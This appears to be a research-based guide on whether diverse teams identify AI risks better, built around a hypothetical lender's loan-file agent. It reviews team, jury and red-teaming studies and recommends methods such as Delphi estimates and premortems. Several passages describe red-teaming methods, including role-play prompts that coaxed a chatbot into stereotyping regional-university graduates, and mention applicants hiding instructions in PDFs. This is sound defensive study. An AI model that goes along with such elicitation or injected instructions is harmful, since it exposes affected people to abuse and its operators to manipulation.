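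| Type of diversity | Somebody's rating | Objective measure |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Job-related | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Ethnic | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Job function | 0.12 | 0.06 |

On objective measures, the gap between demographic and job-related diversity was too small to be statistically significant. Leaders outside the team rated demographically diverse teams lower, but members' own ratings showed no relationship with demographic diversity. This pattern is consistent with managers underrating teams that contain women or ethnic minorities and overrating cross-functional teams, which are in fashion. It doesn't prove such bias, since outside managers may also see faults that members overlook, and sales figures measure something different from a manager's overall opinion.

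Wallrich and colleagues later found a similar pattern with far more data. On objective measures alone, the correlation was about 0.025 for both demographic and job-related diversity. The evidence for preferring task-related diversity is therefore weaker than many summaries imply. Still, job function keeps a small advantage in van Dijk's objective results, and complex work seems to benefit from varied expertise but not varied demographics.

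In another meta-analysis, *It's about the process, not the product*, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams to study what happens inside teams. They expected demographic diversity to make members exchange and discuss more information, but also to make them divide one another into "us" and "them". They found evidence only for the second effect.

### Mock juries

Like people in a risk meeting, jurors have incomplete evidence and must notice what matters and what is missing. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, recruited 200 adults in Michigan, most of whom had reported for real jury duty. They watched a 30-minute video summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault, then deliberated in groups of six for up to an hour. Fourteen of the 29 juries were all White, and the other fifteen had four White and two Black members.

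| Average per jury | Mixed | All White |
|---|---|---|
| Case facts discussed, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Inaccurate statements | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Items of missing evidence mentioned | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Minutes of deliberation | 50.7 | 38.5 |

The third row is closest to risk identification, because jurors had to think of something nobody had shown them, such as the absence of fingerprints. The mixed juries did better on this measure, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

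Much of the improvement came from the White jurors. In mixed groups, they raised an average of 5.3 new facts each and made fewer errors than White jurors in all-White groups. Black jurors raised 4.7 each, about as many as the 4.3 raised by members of all-White juries. Even before the discussion, 34% of White jurors in mixed groups voted privately to convict, compared with 51% in all-White groups. Sommers suggests that sitting with Black jurors made White jurors more anxious to avoid prejudice, and so more careful. The study supports the idea that a new member can improve other people's work, although it did not measure the jurors' motives.

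The mixed juries discussed fewer facts per minute than the all-White juries (0.60 against 0.67), so their wider coverage came with longer discussion. Longer discussion does not easily explain their lower error count, since more talk gives people more chances to make mistakes. Another weakness is that the assistants who scored the recordings could see each jury's racial make-up, although they did not know the hypotheses. The experiment also cannot show which juries decided better, because only one jury convicted, twelve failed to agree within the hour, and nobody knew the correct verdict.

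The subject of the trial probably mattered too. White jurors who worry about prejudice when judging a Black defendant may not worry about it when assessing whether an applicant can hide an instruction in a PDF. For the lender, the result seems most relevant to questions about unequal treatment of applicants. Someone raised racism in five of the all-White juries, and each time another member objected that it was irrelevant. Members made that objection in only two of the nine mixed juries where racism came up. If a lender's team also finds discrimination awkward to discuss, it could fail to list it as a risk.

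Later jury research partly supports Sommers. In a 2022 study by Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera, summarised by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, diverse mock juries used more high-level reasoning than others. Christopher Karpowitz and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in 2024. They explain in *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, that deliberating with more diverse peers changed individual jurors' minds but did not readily change juries' decisions. Dissenters of colour had less influence than White dissenters. *Minds, Not Votes*, a replication that reanalysed the data, reproduced every figure in the main tables but found that the original analysis had treated members of the same jury as independent. When this was corrected, only one of two reported differences in private opinion remained significant.

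### Price bubbles

In an experiment published in 2014, Sheen Levine and colleagues tested how ethnic diversity affects judgement. They set up small markets in Southeast Asia and North America in which participants traded shares for real money. Each share had a true value that participants could calculate. The researchers randomly assigned traders to markets where everyone had the same ethnicity or to mixed ones. The traders saw one another beforehand but traded by computer, without discussion.

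Prices in the mixed markets fitted the true values 58% better. In the uniform markets, traders accepted inflated prices more readily and made more similar pricing errors, and the crashes that followed were worse. The researchers think people place too much confidence in the decisions of others who resemble them. If so, diversity can reduce correlated errors even when the newcomers have no special knowledge, because everyone checks others' decisions more carefully.

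The 58% figure describes the fit of market prices, not the accuracy of individual traders. The experiment also used only a few dozen markets, and because traders in the same market influence one another, the number of markets matters more than the number of traders. Unlike people in a risk meeting, the traders were silent, so mixed markets could benefit from suspicion without the misunderstandings that arise when people have to talk and agree.

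### Hidden profiles

People in groups tend to talk about what they all know already. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in 1985 with groups of four students who had to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. In some groups every member read all the facts, and 83% of these groups chose the best candidate. In others, the researchers divided the same facts so that each member saw only a few of the best candidate's strengths but all of the weaknesses. The members still had all the facts between them, but only 24% of these groups chose correctly. Psychologists call this kind of problem a "hidden profile" because nobody can see the right answer until the members combine what they know.

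The coverage formula explains part of this. If each person mentions any given fact they know with a probability of 0.3, a fact that one person knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while for a fact that all four know the chance is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

In a team of six, the chance that someone mentions a fact everyone knows rises to 88%, while the chance for a fact only one person knows stays at 30%. Adding more people of the same background makes this imbalance worse. The imbalance also arises because people prefer to mention facts that support the opinion they arrived with, and because a fact that several colleagues can confirm seems more reliable than one nobody else has heard of.

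Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found the same problem in a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies and 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of their shared facts than of their unshared ones, and groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Meeting in person rather than communicating by computer made no difference. Groups that brought out more of their unshared facts made better decisions.

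These experiments exaggerate the difficulty in two ways. The researchers arrange the facts so that most people start with the wrong preference, and participants usually don't know who knows what. At the lender, everyone knows that the former loan officer understands loan files, so they can ask. But a loan officer who has handled irregular incomes for ten years may assume the engineers already know that a builder can go two months without an invoice.

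This is why adding a person to a team may add nothing to its work. The lender could appoint the right loan officer, hold a friendly and productive meeting, and still produce the risk register the engineers would have written by themselves. Appointing someone does not draw out what only that person knows, though there are ways to do so. This problem may also help explain why the average correlations are so low, although few of the underlying studies recorded what teams discussed.

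### The McKinsey studies

Many companies know the case for diversity from the consulting firm McKinsey, which published reports on executive diversity and profit in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2023. The 2015 report ranked 366 large companies by the ethnic diversity of their leadership. In the top quarter, 58% had profit margins above the median for their industry and country, compared with 43% in the bottom quarter. The widely quoted claim that diverse companies were 35% more likely to outperform comes from dividing 58 by 43. Later reports gave similar or higher figures.

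In a paper published in 2024, accounting professors Jeremiah Green and John Hand tried to reproduce the result. McKinsey had not released its list of companies, so they used the large American companies in the S&P 500 and applied McKinsey's measure of ethnic diversity to their executives. They found no statistically significant relationship between executives' ethnic diversity and profit margins, sales growth, return on assets or shareholder returns.

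They also objected that McKinsey compared the diversity of executives in a given year with profits from earlier years. Even a perfect correlation could therefore arise because profitable companies go on to appoint more diverse executives.

McKinsey has stood by its findings, though it acknowledges in its reports that correlation is not causation. Green and Hand's test does not prove the original figures wrong, because it covered one country and McKinsey's sample covered several. But McKinsey's data are private, so readers cannot check its result, and the broader evidence suggests a much smaller relationship. Wallrich and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.011 between diversity and company finances, across all types of diversity. If that figure applied to McKinsey's comparison, about 50.6% of the most diverse quarter of companies and 49.4% of the least diverse quarter would beat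 the median, so the most diverse companies would be about 2% more likely to outperform.

Another popular statistic is that diverse teams make better decisions 87% of the time. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* points out that the study behind it compared diverse teams with individuals. The study therefore cannot separate the benefit of diversity from the benefit of having a team.

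### From team performance to noticing risks

A study that measures performance by profits or managers' ratings may miss good risk work, or even count it as a failure. If the lender's team finds a problem in May and delays the June launch, its performance that year looks worse. The benefit is the wrongful refusals the team prevented, which don't appear in sales figures.

The task is different too, since listing harms calls for many separate ideas. Wallrich and colleagues expected diversity to help more with this kind of work than with agreeing on a single best answer. Few studies described their tasks clearly enough to test this properly, and among those that did, the difference was not significant. *Diversity in Teams* (Darova and Duchene, 2024) reports a higher education experiment in which demographic diversity improved performance on creative tasks and reduced it on standard ones. By analogy,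 a mixed team might help the lender more when it first lists possible harms than when it works through a fixed checklist, but a university exercise is weak evidence for that.

The usual measures of diversity are also poorly suited to the lender's question. The most common is the Blau index, which for gender is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of men and women. In a team of ten, going from no women to one raises the index from 0 to 0.18, while going from four to five raises it only from 0.48 to 0.50. The index gives most weight to the first different person, as the coverage formula would suggest, but it doesn't measure what that person knows, so a salesperson in a team of marketers raises it as much as an engineer would.

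The average of 0.042 for job-related diversity is therefore a poor estimate of what one loan officer would add to a team of engineers. It could be much too low if nobody else on the team has read a self-employed applicant's file, and too high if the loan officer doesn't mention in the meeting what such files contain.

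## What studies of AI teams and testers find

General research on teams can't show whether a loan officer would help the lender's engineers find risks in an AI agent. Some researchers have studied people whose work is closer to the lender's, including engineers who build AI models, developers who document them, and testers who try to make them fail. These researchers examined the errors people made, the harms they listed, the outputs they considered harmful, and their success in attacking a system. None of them gave the same AI system to teams with different mixes of people and counted the real risks each team found, so the results bear on the lender's question only indirectly.

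### Errors in engineers' models

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), a field experiment listed in NIST's references for GOVERN 3.1, examined why AI models make biased predictions. About 400 engineers each built a model to predict people's mathematics test scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Each model then predicted the scores of 20,000 new people, for 8.2 million predictions in all. These people had taken the test in an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew their actual scores. The researchers also gave the models pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex, to see whether the prediction changed.

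Around four-fifths of the engineers were taking a university course in machine learning and had little work experience. The others were freelancers who had worked for almost four years on average. Of the whole group, 71% were men and only about 5% were Black or Latino. The researchers assigned each engineer at random to one of four conditions:

- unrepresentative training data, with realistic gaps in who it covered;
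- representative training data;
- the unrepresentative data, with a reminder that AI models can be biased;
- the unrepresentative data, with the reminder and a jargon-free guide to correcting for such gaps.

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) say in their public registration of the experiment that the gaps worked against women. They also varied the accuracy a model needed to pass and the size of the reward for accuracy.

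Unrepresentative data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' own behaviour, because those who received it worked longer and responded more to the rewards. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their scatter rather than their bias. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. A team can therefore know about a risk and still fail to fix it. These results give the lender a reason to obtain more past files from self-employed applicants before it spends much on warnings.

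Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored lower on a test of implicit gender bias built less biased models. In its original headline about the study, VentureBeat called white men the worst at reducing AI bias. It later corrected both the headline and the article.

In the experiment, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make correlated errors, most clearly when they were of the same sex. Two men's models often went wrong on the same people, so averaging them removed little of the error. A man's and a woman's models were equally good at predicting but made unrelated errors, so their average was more accurate, as the variance formula predicts. The researchers' four-page summary doesn't give the size of the correlations or of the gain in accuracy.

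Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share, such as an underestimate of women's scores caused by the training data. So although mixing the sexes improved accuracy, this doesn't mean it made the predictions fairer.

The researchers calculated these team gains by combining the models of people who had worked alone. In a real team, one engineer might catch a colleague's mistake, or might persuade everyone to use the same method and so make their errors more alike. Men and women may also have taken different courses or preferred different techniques, and that alone could explain why their errors differed. A lender with several candidate models can run them on past applications and measure how often they go wrong on the same ones, rather than guess from the sex of the engineers who built them.

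### Who lists which harms

Studies that compare what different kinds of people write about the risks of AI give better evidence on listing harms than studies of predicting test scores. Developers often describe risks in a model card, a page of documentation that accompanies a published model. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from about 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They compared these with 967 risks that researchers had described in academic and industry frameworks, and with 869 incidents from a public database of news reports about AI failures.

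Developers concentrated on what they could see in the model itself. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the risks they mentioned, and technical failures and limitations another 37%. These are real problems, but together they account for only about half of the incidents. The other categories show larger differences in emphasis:

| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
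|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud and disinformation campaigns | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Overreliance, such as loan officers no longer opening the files, accounts for about one in 170 of the risks that developers mention. A lender that built its risk register from its supplier's documentation would probably list biased recommendations and misread payslips, but could easily omit the officers' overreliance.

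Adding a researcher to a team of developers would help with overreliance, but less with fraud. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of the incidents, and both groups of experts give malicious use less attention than its share of incidents would suggest. Rao and colleagues think this is because such harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour. Experts with different training can thus share a blind spot. To learn how applicants might use AI to forge payslips, the lender should ask someone who investigates fraud.

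These figures measure emphasis, and a risk needs only one mention to get into a risk register. Developers' 4% still amounts to about 1,500 mentions of malicious use, though many are copies of one another. More seriously, most developers mentioned no risks at all. Only 14% of the model cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. Only about 2% of all the cards therefore had a risk section with real content.

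The comparison isn't entirely fair to developers either. A model card describes a general model, often before anyone has decided what to use it for, while researchers writing a framework try to cover everything. The incident database depends on what journalists report, and they are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a gradual change in how loan officers work. Rao and colleagues therefore regard researchers' interest in slow, systemic harms as foresight, even though few such incidents appear in the database.

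*Particip-AI* (2024) surveyed members of the public about how AI uses of their choice could cause harm. Asked about misuse, participants most often named social and psychological effects (35%) and economic ones (33%), with manipulation and misinformation at about 13% each. Asked about poor performance, they most often named economic harm (34%), mostly financial disturbance. They readily considered how a mistake would harm the person affected. But because they were asked directly about misuse, their answers aren't comparable with what developers wrote unprompted.

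*Anticipating Impacts* (2023) comes closer to a direct comparison. It invited several groups with a stake in the news to write fictional scenarios about generative AI in journalism. The groups described different impacts and proposed different remedies, and the scenarios included some new themes. This supports the coverage argument, but a longer or more varied list isn't necessarily better, because some of the additional harms may never happen. Lay people can also contribute after the harms have been listed. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) showed participants harms that the researchers had already selected and asked who could prevent them, so it studied how to treat risks rather than how to find them.

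The lender could copy the scenario method cheaply by asking a self-employed builder, a debt adviser and a loan officer each to write a page about an application that goes wrong. It could then check which of the harms they describe are missing from the engineers' list.

### Who considers an output harmful

A team also has to judge whether an output it has found is harmful, and people disagree about this. The largest relevant test is a red-teaming exercise at Google, described in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). Red teaming means trying to make an AI system fail in order to find its faults. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's language models, trying to make it break safety rules. A pool of 286 people, many of them also testers, rated whether the model had broken them.

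Some testers had instructions to make the model produce hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes about a particular group, defined by race, sex or both. In these conversations the researchers compared people who belonged to the attacked group with people who didn't, first as raters and then as testers. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if membership of the group made no difference:

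| Result | Members of the attacked group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater says the model produced hate speech | 50% | 41% | Below 0.01 |
| Rater says the model produced stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Tester makes the model break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Tester makes the model break the intended rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |

Raters who belonged to the attacked group reported more hate speech than outsiders did, by about 90 violations per 1,000 conversations. For stereotypes, the difference was small enough to be chance. With the two rules combined, group members reported violations 45% of the time and outsiders 39%. (The paper's main text gives the outsiders' figure as 30%, which contradicts its tables.) Only 17% of the conversations had raters of both kinds, so differences between the conversations may explain part of the gap.

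Group members were stricter, but the raters' written reasons suggest that each kind of rater reported some problems that the other accepted. Group members more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model let a user's offensive remark pass, and more likely to excuse an answer that contained a disclaimer.

No independent standard can show which ratings were right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the attacked group's views should count for more because its members know the stereotypes and because they suffer the harm. The first reason is about accuracy, so this experiment can't confirm it. The second is a version of the argument that affected people have a right to a say.

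The raters' agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement was unrelated to identity. Some raters had understood the instructions differently and disagreed, for example, about whether a fictional story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it. When two raters' judgments were far apart, a third rater read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave a separate verdict. These third raters usually accepted part of each argument, and the researchers learned from their explanations which words in the rules were unclear.

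The lender will face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent's summaries describe builders as having "unreliable" incomes. Four salaried reviewers may see a neutral description, while a fifth, who used to be self-employed, sees an insult that will influence the loan officer. A majority vote would remove the fifth opinion from the record. Keeping each rating with its reason takes little effort and lets the risk owner decide whether the minority has noticed something the others missed.

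### Who makes the system fail

The Google exercise found no clear benefit from matching testers to the attacked group when the task was to make the model fail, which is closer to risk identification than rating its outputs is. Testers who belonged to that group did slightly better at making the model break any rule and slightly worse at making it break the intended one. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a modest advantage from matching could still exist.

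In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about what affected people can do. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of universities in Seoul. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce stereotypes about people like them. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

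The participants drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive district wanted tutors from prestigious universities. She or he therefore asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a graduate of a regional university and then gossips about the interview to a friend. Others pursued a subject when an answer gave them a familiar feeling of unease. One participant argued that people who had never experienced the stereotype couldn't ask the deeper questions.

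That may be true, but the study can't confirm it because it had no comparison group. Graduates of Seoul universities might have done as well with the 20-minute lesson and prompt templates that every participant received. The participants also judged their own success. Kim and colleagues cite the Google ratings as evidence that lived experience is a form of expertise, but the same exercise showed no similar advantage when people attacked the model.

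The two studies' results may differ because their testers were given different instructions. Google's testers received an automatically generated brief that specified the rule to break, the group to target, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate. An outsider with such a brief doesn't have to think of a group to target, and personal experience may help most with that step. The Korean participants had only general templates and had to invent the situations themselves. An experiment that gave insiders and outsiders equally loose instructions could test this explanation.

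Instructions seem to influence what testers look for. Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of conversations by subject, comparing their own exercise at Google with two earlier ones, by the AI company Anthropic and at the hacking conference DEF CON. Testers in the earlier exercises had more freedom. About 42% of conversations in the Google sample fell into two clusters about racism and bias against women, compared with 6% and 3% in the other two, where testers had drifted towards subjects such as crime and personal data. The exercises also used different models and people, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

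A fourth sample contained conversations that ordinary users had reported because the AI did something undesirable. About 30% of these were in a cluster of requests for advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% of the testers' conversations in the three exercises. Testers of every background were looking for dramatic failures rather than the mundane ones that users ran into. The lender should therefore have someone submit both files with hidden instructions and honest applications, including one with three invoices a year.

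The researchers also found that the model was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some groups of non-White women than one would predict by adding up its behaviour towards each race and each sex. They could detect this because their detailed briefs covered combinations of race and sex. Similarly, a lender that tests the agent on women and on self-employed people separately might miss a fault that affects self-employed women.

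Testers' professional training matters too, although the evidence comes from interviews. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, spoke to 22 people who create or use collections of attacks for testing language models. Their disciplines influenced whether they treated the work as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. They generally paid too little attention to who would use a system, in what setting, and over how many exchanges. If the lender tested with a collection of one-line attacks, it would learn little about an agent that reads a 40-page file and then asks the applicant for more.

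### Stress and agency among affected testers

The best-measured results of the Korean study are about the testers. Kim and colleagues gave them psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Distress rose by about 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect, and negative feelings by about 1.0. The testers became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities (0.7) and thought less of their group (0.5). Their personal self-esteem and positive feelings didn't change significantly.

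Some participants took the chatbot's insults as the opinion of society as a whole, because it had learned from so many people's writing. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though the researchers had excluded seven applicants who seemed at risk of trauma, offered a meditation break, and had staff with counselling training watch for distress.

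Yet most participants valued the experience, and 14 said that 45 minutes was too short. In interviews they said they had gone from relying on AI to examining it critically, and several felt that they were protecting others from the same treatment. One said that a successful attack hurt but also made them proud. These were volunteers talking to the researchers immediately afterwards, so they may have stressed the positives. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking one's own group from that of reading offensive text in general. Nobody checked whether the distress lasted.

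So far, there is better evidence that the work harms testers from affected groups than that they are better at finding faults, which is a reason to let them choose their tasks. They could review outputs, where group membership has made a measurable difference, while others carry out most of the attacks. Reviewing can also be upsetting, but the lender's testers would mostly read payslips and summaries, which should be easier than reading insults about themselves.

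### What developers believe about diversity

Developers who work in diverse teams often believe that diversity helps them find problems. de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, questioned 25 professionals on four AI projects at a software company that operates in Brazil and Portugal. The projects included a sign-language translator and a facial-recognition system for a cosmetics company. Participants said diversity had six benefits, including helping them notice bias, empathize more with users and make fairer decisions.

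The most persuasive accounts are specific. One team had treated accessibility as a side issue until a deaf colleague made the others reconsider how people would interact with the product. Another team revised its dataset to include people with vitiligo and other visible skin conditions, whom standard models represented badly. The deaf colleague knew something about the product's users that the rest of the team didn't, which fits the view that a demographic difference helps when it brings relevant knowledge. It doesn't imply that the same colleague would have noticed more faults in, say, the company's industrial prediction project.

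The interviews record what people believe, and nobody counted the biases each team found or missed. One participant argued that understanding the problem without deaf colleagues would have taken a lot of effort and money. This is plausible but untested, and the team might have learned as much by hiring deaf consultants for a week.

The study was also likely to produce a favourable picture. The researchers chose projects and people partly by availability, and some participants recommended others. The interviewers knew who was answering, and the subject was how diversity helps with bias, which most people in the field consider a good cause. No one reported any conflict in their team, although earlier studies of software teams have found tension and misunderstandings. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given socially acceptable answers. Their study is a useful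 source of hypotheses, such as that a team member who resembles the intended users will question design assumptions earlier. A later study could test that by recording who raised each problem and when.

### How far each study answers the question

The studies vary in what they compared, and several compared nothing:

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Does it show that team composition improves risk identification? |
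|---|---|---|---|
| Cowgill and colleagues | Training data, reminders, guidance and rewards, at random; engineers' demographics, not at random | Accuracy and bias of predictions | No. Combining men's and women's models improved accuracy, but the researchers observed no real teams |
| Rao and colleagues | Source of the list: developers, researchers or news reports | Share of each type of risk | Indirectly. Professions emphasise different harms, but can share blind spots |
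| *Particip-AI* | Type of harm in the question: misuse or poor performance | Harms that participants named | No. It shows what participants think of |
| *Anticipating Impacts* | Stakeholder group | Impacts and remedies in written scenarios | Partly. Groups listed different impacts, which need not be more accurate |
| Weidinger and colleagues, raters | Whether the rater belonged to the attacked group | Ratings of rule-breaking | Partly. Group members reported more hate speech, with no independent standard |
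| Weidinger and colleagues, testers | Whether the tester belonged to the attacked group | Success in making the model break rules | No. The differences were not significant |
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing; the same people before and after the task | Self-rated success, distress and self-esteem | No. There was no comparison group |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | Nothing; interviews | Accounts of how people create and use test data | No. It suggests that discipline influences what testers look for |
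| de Souza Santos and colleagues | Nothing; interviews | Beliefs about the benefits of diversity | No. Nobody measured how many problems the teams found |

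## Choosing the team and running its discussions

Since nobody has tested whole AI risk teams against one another, the lender has to build its procedure from methods that researchers tested one at a time, mostly on other tasks. It should start with the system, because it has to work out what the team needs to know before it can tell whose knowledge is missing.

### Finding the missing knowledge

The lender first writes a page about the agent and the people it affects. Besides basic facts about the system, NIST suggests recording whether the AI will support or replace a human decision, and asking whether a method without AI would work. The list of people should go beyond applicants, because a refusal also affects the partner on a joint application, and bank statements contain the names of landlords, employers and former spouses.

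The lender then lists the kinds of knowledge needed to foresee harm. One way to do this is to follow a single application from the upload page to the final letter, asking at each stage who would notice a mistake first. An engineer might notice that the agent had skipped a page, and a loan officer might notice that it had treated a builder's slow January as unemployment, but neither would know what the applicant did after being refused.

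Next, the lender marks who on the team has each kind of knowledge. "Yes" means that the person has handled real cases, and "some" means training or second-hand knowledge:

| Knowledge needed | Engineer | Security specialist | Lawyer | Former loan officer | Debt adviser (added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the model misreads documents | Yes | Some | – | – | – |
| How people deceive or attack the agent | Some | Yes | – | Some | – |
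| Lending and discrimination law | – | – | Yes | Some | Some |
| What irregular incomes look like in real files | – | – | – | Yes | Some |
| How loan officers work when they are busy | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| What a wrong refusal does to a household | – | – | – | – | Yes |

None of the original four members could fill in the last row. The lender closes the gap by paying for two days' work from a debt adviser, who sees people after lenders have refused them. The table also shows that only the former loan officer knows how officers work when they are busy, so the team would lose that knowledge if this person left.

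The lender should ask for an example before it writes "yes", since people overestimate how well they understand things. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, participants rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and locks, and gave lower ratings after trying to explain how the devices work.

A more serious weakness is that the table can only reveal gaps in rows that somebody thought to include. Each new member should therefore add a row. The debt adviser might point out that people in financial trouble often stop opening their post. If the agent asks such an applicant for another payslip and gets no reply, the lender counts the application as withdrawn, so the harm never appears in the agent's error rate.

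It makes sense for the lender to hire or train someone for missing knowledge it needs every week, and to pay an outside expert for knowledge it needs for only a few days. A paid panel of affected people is better when their experiences differ too much for one person to describe. Panellists would add thorough knowledge of their own cases to the debt adviser's outside view of hundreds. At an invented rate of $60 an hour, a panel of six self-employed applicants attending two three-hour sessions would cost 6 × 6 × $60 = $2,160.

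Nobody seems to have tested whether such a table leads to a better risk register. The argument for making one is that it takes about an hour and applies the coverage formula directly, by identifying the harms that nobody present is likely to notice.

### Committees, project teams and outside consultation

The people in the table could sit on a permanent committee or on a team formed for one system, or they could remain outsiders whom the lender consults. The ratings here are judgements, because no study has compared the three on AI risk work:

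| | Permanent committee | Team for one system | Outside consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff time all year, shared across systems | Several weeks of staff time per system | Fees, plus time to recruit and brief people |
| Speed | Ready at once, but slow if it meets monthly | Slow to assemble, then fast | Often several weeks |
| Independence | Moderate: members work for the lender but not for the project | Weak if members' bonuses depend on the launch | Strongest, unless the lender picks friendly people |
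| Influence | Strong if it can refuse a launch | Strong on design, weaker on the launch | Weak unless the lender promises to answer |

A bank with two hundred AI systems has good reason to keep a standing committee, because its members may recognise a fault they saw in another system last year. But when Ralph Katz studied 50 project groups at a research and development centre in 1982, he found that performance tended to be lower in groups whose members had worked together for five years or more. These groups also communicated less with people outside the group. The study doesn't prove that long service caused the lower performance, but rotating a few members each year is an easy precaution.

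NIST describes a "three lines of defense" structure, with separate teams for development, risk management and audit, but acknowledges that it may be impractical for smaller organisations. A lender with forty employees could instead let two senior people with no stake in the launch refuse it. It could then form a team for the agent and pay for outside expertise the team lacks.

### Listing risks alone

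Before the meeting, each member reads the description of the agent and lists its risks alone. This step has the best experimental support of any in the procedure. Psychologists have tested it by comparing groups that talk with "nominal groups", the same number of people working separately. The researchers combine the separate lists and remove duplicates. In a 1958 experiment at Yale, students answered questions such as what would happen if people grew an extra thumb. The nominal groups produced about twice as many ideas as the groups that talked. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) reviewed 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, all with pairs, found no difference.

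Groups that brainstorm aloud produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, mainly because only one person can talk at a time. In a half-hour meeting, six people average five minutes of speaking time each, while six people writing alone each have thirty. Waiting also makes people forget ideas or stop looking for new ones. To isolate this effect, Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms with lights that showed when someone else was talking. Those who had to wait their turn produced roughly half as many ideas as those who could speak at any time. A later review, *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), also identifies taking turns as the major cause.

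Fear of looking foolish contributes too. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* describes an experiment with groups of four in which participants who were told that the other three were all experts offered the fewest ideas, and those who were told nothing about the others offered the most. A debt adviser in a room full of engineers is in much the same position as the participants who were told they were with experts.

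These experiments mostly measured how many ideas students produced on unfamiliar subjects, and a long list of risks may include many that will never happen. The advantage of working alone also shrinks when people have a lot of evidence to consider, which is a reason to have them list risks early in the project. A manager may have to insist that people work alone, since those who have just done so still tend to believe a group would do better.

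Someone outside the project then combines the lists and removes the names, so that members first read each risk without knowing whether it came from the chief engineer or the newest recruit. In a team of six, this protects members only partly, because everyone will guess who wrote about unopened post. Members then spend ten minutes adding to the list. *Stimulated by Novelty* explains that other people's ideas can prompt new ones through fresh associations. Reading those ideas also avoids the delay of listening to them.

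### Delphi estimates and premortems

Once the team has a list of harms, it can use the Delphi method to estimate how often each one will happen. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s. Members give their estimates and reasons anonymously, a coordinator shares them with the group, and everyone may revise their estimates, usually over two or three rounds.

At the lender, five members might first estimate 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150 wrong recommendations a year for self-employed applicants, with a median of 40. The person who wrote 150 explains that the supplier tested the agent on clean PDFs, while a third of real applicants send phone photographs. In the second round the estimates are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 110, with a median of 60. The explanation is more useful than the new median because the lender now knows to test the agent on photographs.

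People easily mistake agreement for accuracy. In an early trial of the Delphi method at RAND, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs would cut American arms production by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end, but nobody could check whether the final range was right. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies in which accuracy could be checked. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. They were also more accurate than a plain average of first estimates in 12 of 16 studies. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, so a small team could reasonably stop after two rounds.

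A premortem helps with risks that members find awkward to mention. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised it, has the leader announce that the project has failed disastrously. Everyone then spends a few minutes writing down why. At the lender, the leader might say, "It is next December, and the regulator has ordered us to switch the agent off." A member who would hesitate to criticise the June launch can do so as part of the exercise.

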